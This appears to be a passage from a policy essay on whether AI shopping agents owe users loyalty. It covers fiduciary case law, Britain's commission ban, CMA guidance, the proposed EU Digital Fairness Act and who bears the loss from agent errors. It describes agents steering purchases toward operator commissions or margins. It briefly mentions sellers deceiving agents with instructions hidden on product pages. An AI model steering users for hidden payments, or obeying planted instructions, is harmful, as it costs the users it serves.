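A human agent who negotiates a purchase for a client is normally a fiduciary, which means the agent must put the client's interests first and may not take money from the seller without the client's informed consent. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), a consultancy helped a group of investors buy a hotel in Monte Carlo and took a €10 million commission from the seller. The UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the investors because they hadn't given informed consent to it.

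The reasons for the duty also apply to AI agents, because the client gives up control over the details, knows less than the agent and can't watch it work. Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) makes a similar argument about online companies that hold people's personal data. Lina Khan and David Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) replies that a company can't easily be loyal to users when its profits depend on working against them and its directors also owe duties to shareholders.

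Their objection is strongest against platform-owned agents, and British courts have made a similar distinction. In August 2025 the Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers weren't fiduciaries, even though the lenders paid them commission, because a dealer is plainly selling the car for its own benefit. One customer still won under a separate law on unfair credit agreements. Nobody had properly explained to him the commission on his loan, which was 55% of what the loan cost him. A marketplace's agent looks more like the dealer than like the hotel buyers' consultant, so a court might well decide that it owes no loyalty unless a statute, such as the one Senator Warner has drafted, requires it.

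Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, is working with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on "loyalty by design". According to Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit*, the framework covers how agents should disclose incentives, manage conflicts, support portable preferences and be evaluated against measurable consumer outcomes. Measurement matters most for enforcement, because a court could do more with a finding that, for example, an agent's users paid 8% more than the cheapest equivalent than with a vague promise of loyalty. Consumer Reports has a stake in such a standard, since its own AI adviser, AskCR, would look good under it, but the organisation is independent of sellers.

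Some evidence suggests that loyalty duties change behaviour. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied US sales of variable annuities, a retirement product for which insurers pay brokers a commission. Sales were about five times as sensitive to the broker's interests as to the investor's, which is roughly equivalent to *k* = 5 in the steering model. After the government proposed a fiduciary rule in 2016, sales of the most expensive annuities fell by 52%. A court struck down the rule two years later.

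### What Britain's commission ban did

Britain went further than requiring disclosure or imposing a general duty. From 31 December 2012, it barred investment companies from paying commission to financial advisers who recommended their products to retail customers. Customers now agree the fee directly with their adviser.

A 2014 review by Europe Economics for the UK's financial regulator found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell after those commissions ended. Product charges dropped by at least as much as the old commissions, though some customers paid more for advice. The fall in sales is fairly good evidence that commissions had been influencing recommendations, since the products had not become worse.

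However, fewer people got advice. The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, partly because the same reform required better qualifications. Several large banks stopped advising ordinary savers. An official review in 2016 reported that the share of investment products sold without advice had risen from around 40% to around two-thirds. By 2024, only about 9% of adults had received regulated financial advice in the previous year. People with small savings were often unwilling to pay several hundred pounds for advice that had seemed free.

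This problem should be smaller for purchasing agents, because an adviser's time is expensive while an agent can compare flights for about a dollar. Some people would still lose a free agent if a ban on commissions removed its funding, and those who shop little would have the least reason to subscribe to a paid one.

A commission ban also misses companies that sell their own products. British advisers may still work for a firm that runs its own investment funds, though the regulator restricts how far the firm can subsidise advice with profits from the funds. A ban on affiliate fees would still let a marketplace earn €25 on fare C, because that is its own margin rather than a fee from another company. The ban might even favour platform-owned agents by reducing their independent competitors' income.

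### British guidance

The UK has mostly applied existing consumer law to agents. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

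The guidance describes a deal-comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest match. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers. If its agent never looked at Beauvais, the service would have to disclose that. These disclosures are similar to the log's fields for sellers searched and payments, but the guidance doesn't require a record of each purchase.

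Muse's launch in Britain on 24 November 2026 was a test of this approach. The CMA (2026) confirmed that consumer law covers personal agents. Its chief executive said that Meta had made its terms fairer after talks with the CMA, which now needed to examine how Muse works in practice, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that Meta also agreed to report voluntarily to the data protection regulator. But Meta turned down the financial regulator's suggestion of a joint test before the launch, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026).

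People seem to want these safeguards. Lewis Silkin cites a survey from the regulators' work in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another survey, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake, though they could presumably act on that only if they noticed the mistake.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, argued in 2025 that the European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act should cover agents explicitly (MLex, *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says*, 2025). Older consumer laws assume that a person reads the page and presses the button. Busch's proposals include making agents show users what they are doing, let users override them and log the reasons for their decisions (Tamim, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to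 Regulate Agentic AI*, 2025). The European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, had similar concerns. The principles in its *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* cover conflicts of interest and the disclosure of "pre-set parameters", which are much the same as an operator's defaults.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, took up part of this advice. Its Article 26 would apply to businesses that offer consumers software that can make contracts for them. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that this covers a retailer's own assistant as well as an independent agent. On first use, customers would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only those that meet criteria they set, such as a maximum price, or none. They could change this choice at any time.

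A stricter rule would apply if the operator is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the seller. The agent would then have to disclose this and ask the customer to confirm, even if she had chosen full autonomy. For example, an agent paid by the airline would have to ask before buying the Lisbon flight, even though a subscription-funded agent could buy it without asking.

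The evidence on disclosure suggests that many people would simply press "confirm". The rule may work better by discouraging commissions. Operators would have to give them up to offer fully automatic shopping, which is a stronger incentive than a warning label.

Two uncertainties could weaken the rule considerably. Lawyers at Bristows question whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts as payment for "proposing" the contract, according to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. They also question whether a seller's own agent has a conflict of interest when it recommends the seller's goods. William Fry thinks the text may imply that it does, in which case Amazon's agent could never buy from Amazon's own stock without asking. Otherwise, the rule would burden independent agents and exempt the platforms with the most to gain from steering.

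CIOtrends reports that the confirmation screen would have to show the price and the seller. That would not reveal a cheaper fare the agent had rejected. The law firms' summaries do not mention a general duty to log decisions, which Busch had recommended. Courts and authorities could order a company to disclose evidence of how an online practice works, but this would help only if the company has kept that evidence.

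Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) notes that consumers would keep their right to sue over unfair practices. Few would sue over the €20 that the Lisbon traveller loses on fare C, but 50,000 such customers would have lost €1 million between them. Under the accompanying enforcement proposal, a Commission finding that a company had broken the rules would count as conclusive proof in later claims over the same practice. A consumer group could then concentrate on how much each customer lost.

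The Act is still a proposal, and Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would apply 12 months after entering into force. The Digital Services Act took about 22 months from proposal to adoption. If this Act moves at the same pace, its rules would apply from late 2029.

### Who pays when the agent is the user's own

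If a person's own agent buys the wrong ticket, the seller will usually treat the order as binding, since it had no way to know about the mistake. Singapore's highest court took a similar view of automated trades in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, software bought coins at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the court held that they were valid because the programmer of the seller's software hadn't known that buyers would be acting by mistake.

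Buyers can reverse some errors anyway. EU law gives people 14 days to return most goods they buy online, but this right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so the Lisbon traveller would probably have to keep her ticket.

A buyer using an independent agent could also complain to its operator. Meta now promises "reasonable skill and care" in its British terms, Media Drum World reports, but it also warns that Muse may give inaccurate answers or fail to complete tasks as intended. If the buyer approved a wrong order, her complaint could be harder to win. It is unclear whether Section 75, the British law that makes credit card companies jointly liable for purchases between £100 and £30,000, applies when someone buys through an AI platform. The Digital Fairness Act wouldn't settle these questions in Europe, because it leaves mistaken purchases to each country's contract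 law.

A user-owned agent may have no operator to complain to. The volunteers who write open-source software normally disclaim responsibility for it, and the supplier of a rented model can say that the model only produced text. The EU's product liability rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 cover software, but people can claim compensation under them only for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for an overpriced ticket. The rules also exempt open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

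The user therefore carries most of the risk, but spending limits like those in British open banking can reduce it without anyone having to prove fault. In a British trial, an AI agent operating within such limits paid for nine small pizzas directly from a customer's Lloyds account.

She should have a better claim if the seller deceived her agent, for example with instructions hidden on a product page. William Fry points out that even this claim is uncertain under the proposed Act, because its ban on deceptive design protects consumers' decisions, and an agent's decision may not count as a consumer's.

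### Scoring the three kinds of agent

The table below gives each kind of agent two scores, one for conditions in late 2026 and one for a set of duties that no country has yet adopted in full. Under these duties, operators would keep the decision log and show it to users, let an authority run paired audits with real payment data, and owe a duty of loyalty, with compensation for breaches.

Platform-owned agents would improve the most, because they have the most to reveal and a single company would answer for both the advice and the sale. User-owned agents already do well on records, but the duties would add little for them, since the duties bind operators and a user-owned agent may not have one. Testing these agents also takes skill. A user can rerun her agent's choice with the offers shuffled, but few people will, so the score holds only if someone else tests popular set-ups and publishes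 the results.

| Agent | Recorded | Visible to the user | Testable | Corrected and compensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-owned, now | Partly: the platform decides what to keep | No: the user sees the order but not the rejected offers | Partly: outsiders can compare prices but not margins | Partly: faults and false statements, but not a worse lawful choice |
| Platform-owned, with duties | Yes | Yes | Yes, by an authority with payment data | Yes: one company is liable |
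| Independent, now | Partly: the operator decides what to keep | Partly: some show their steps, but rarely their payments | Partly: outsiders can't see commissions | Partly: the operator and the seller may blame each other |
| Independent, with duties | Yes | Yes, except for offers that sellers withheld | Yes, by an authority with payment data | Mostly: the operator pays, if it has the money or insurance |
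| User-owned, now | Yes, if the user keeps logs | Yes, except for offers that sellers withheld | Partly: possible for skilled users | Partly: the user can fix the rule but bears the loss |
| User-owned, with duties | Yes, if the user keeps logs | Yes, except for offers that sellers withheld | Mostly: outside testers can check common set-ups | Partly: the user still bears the loss from her agent's own errors |
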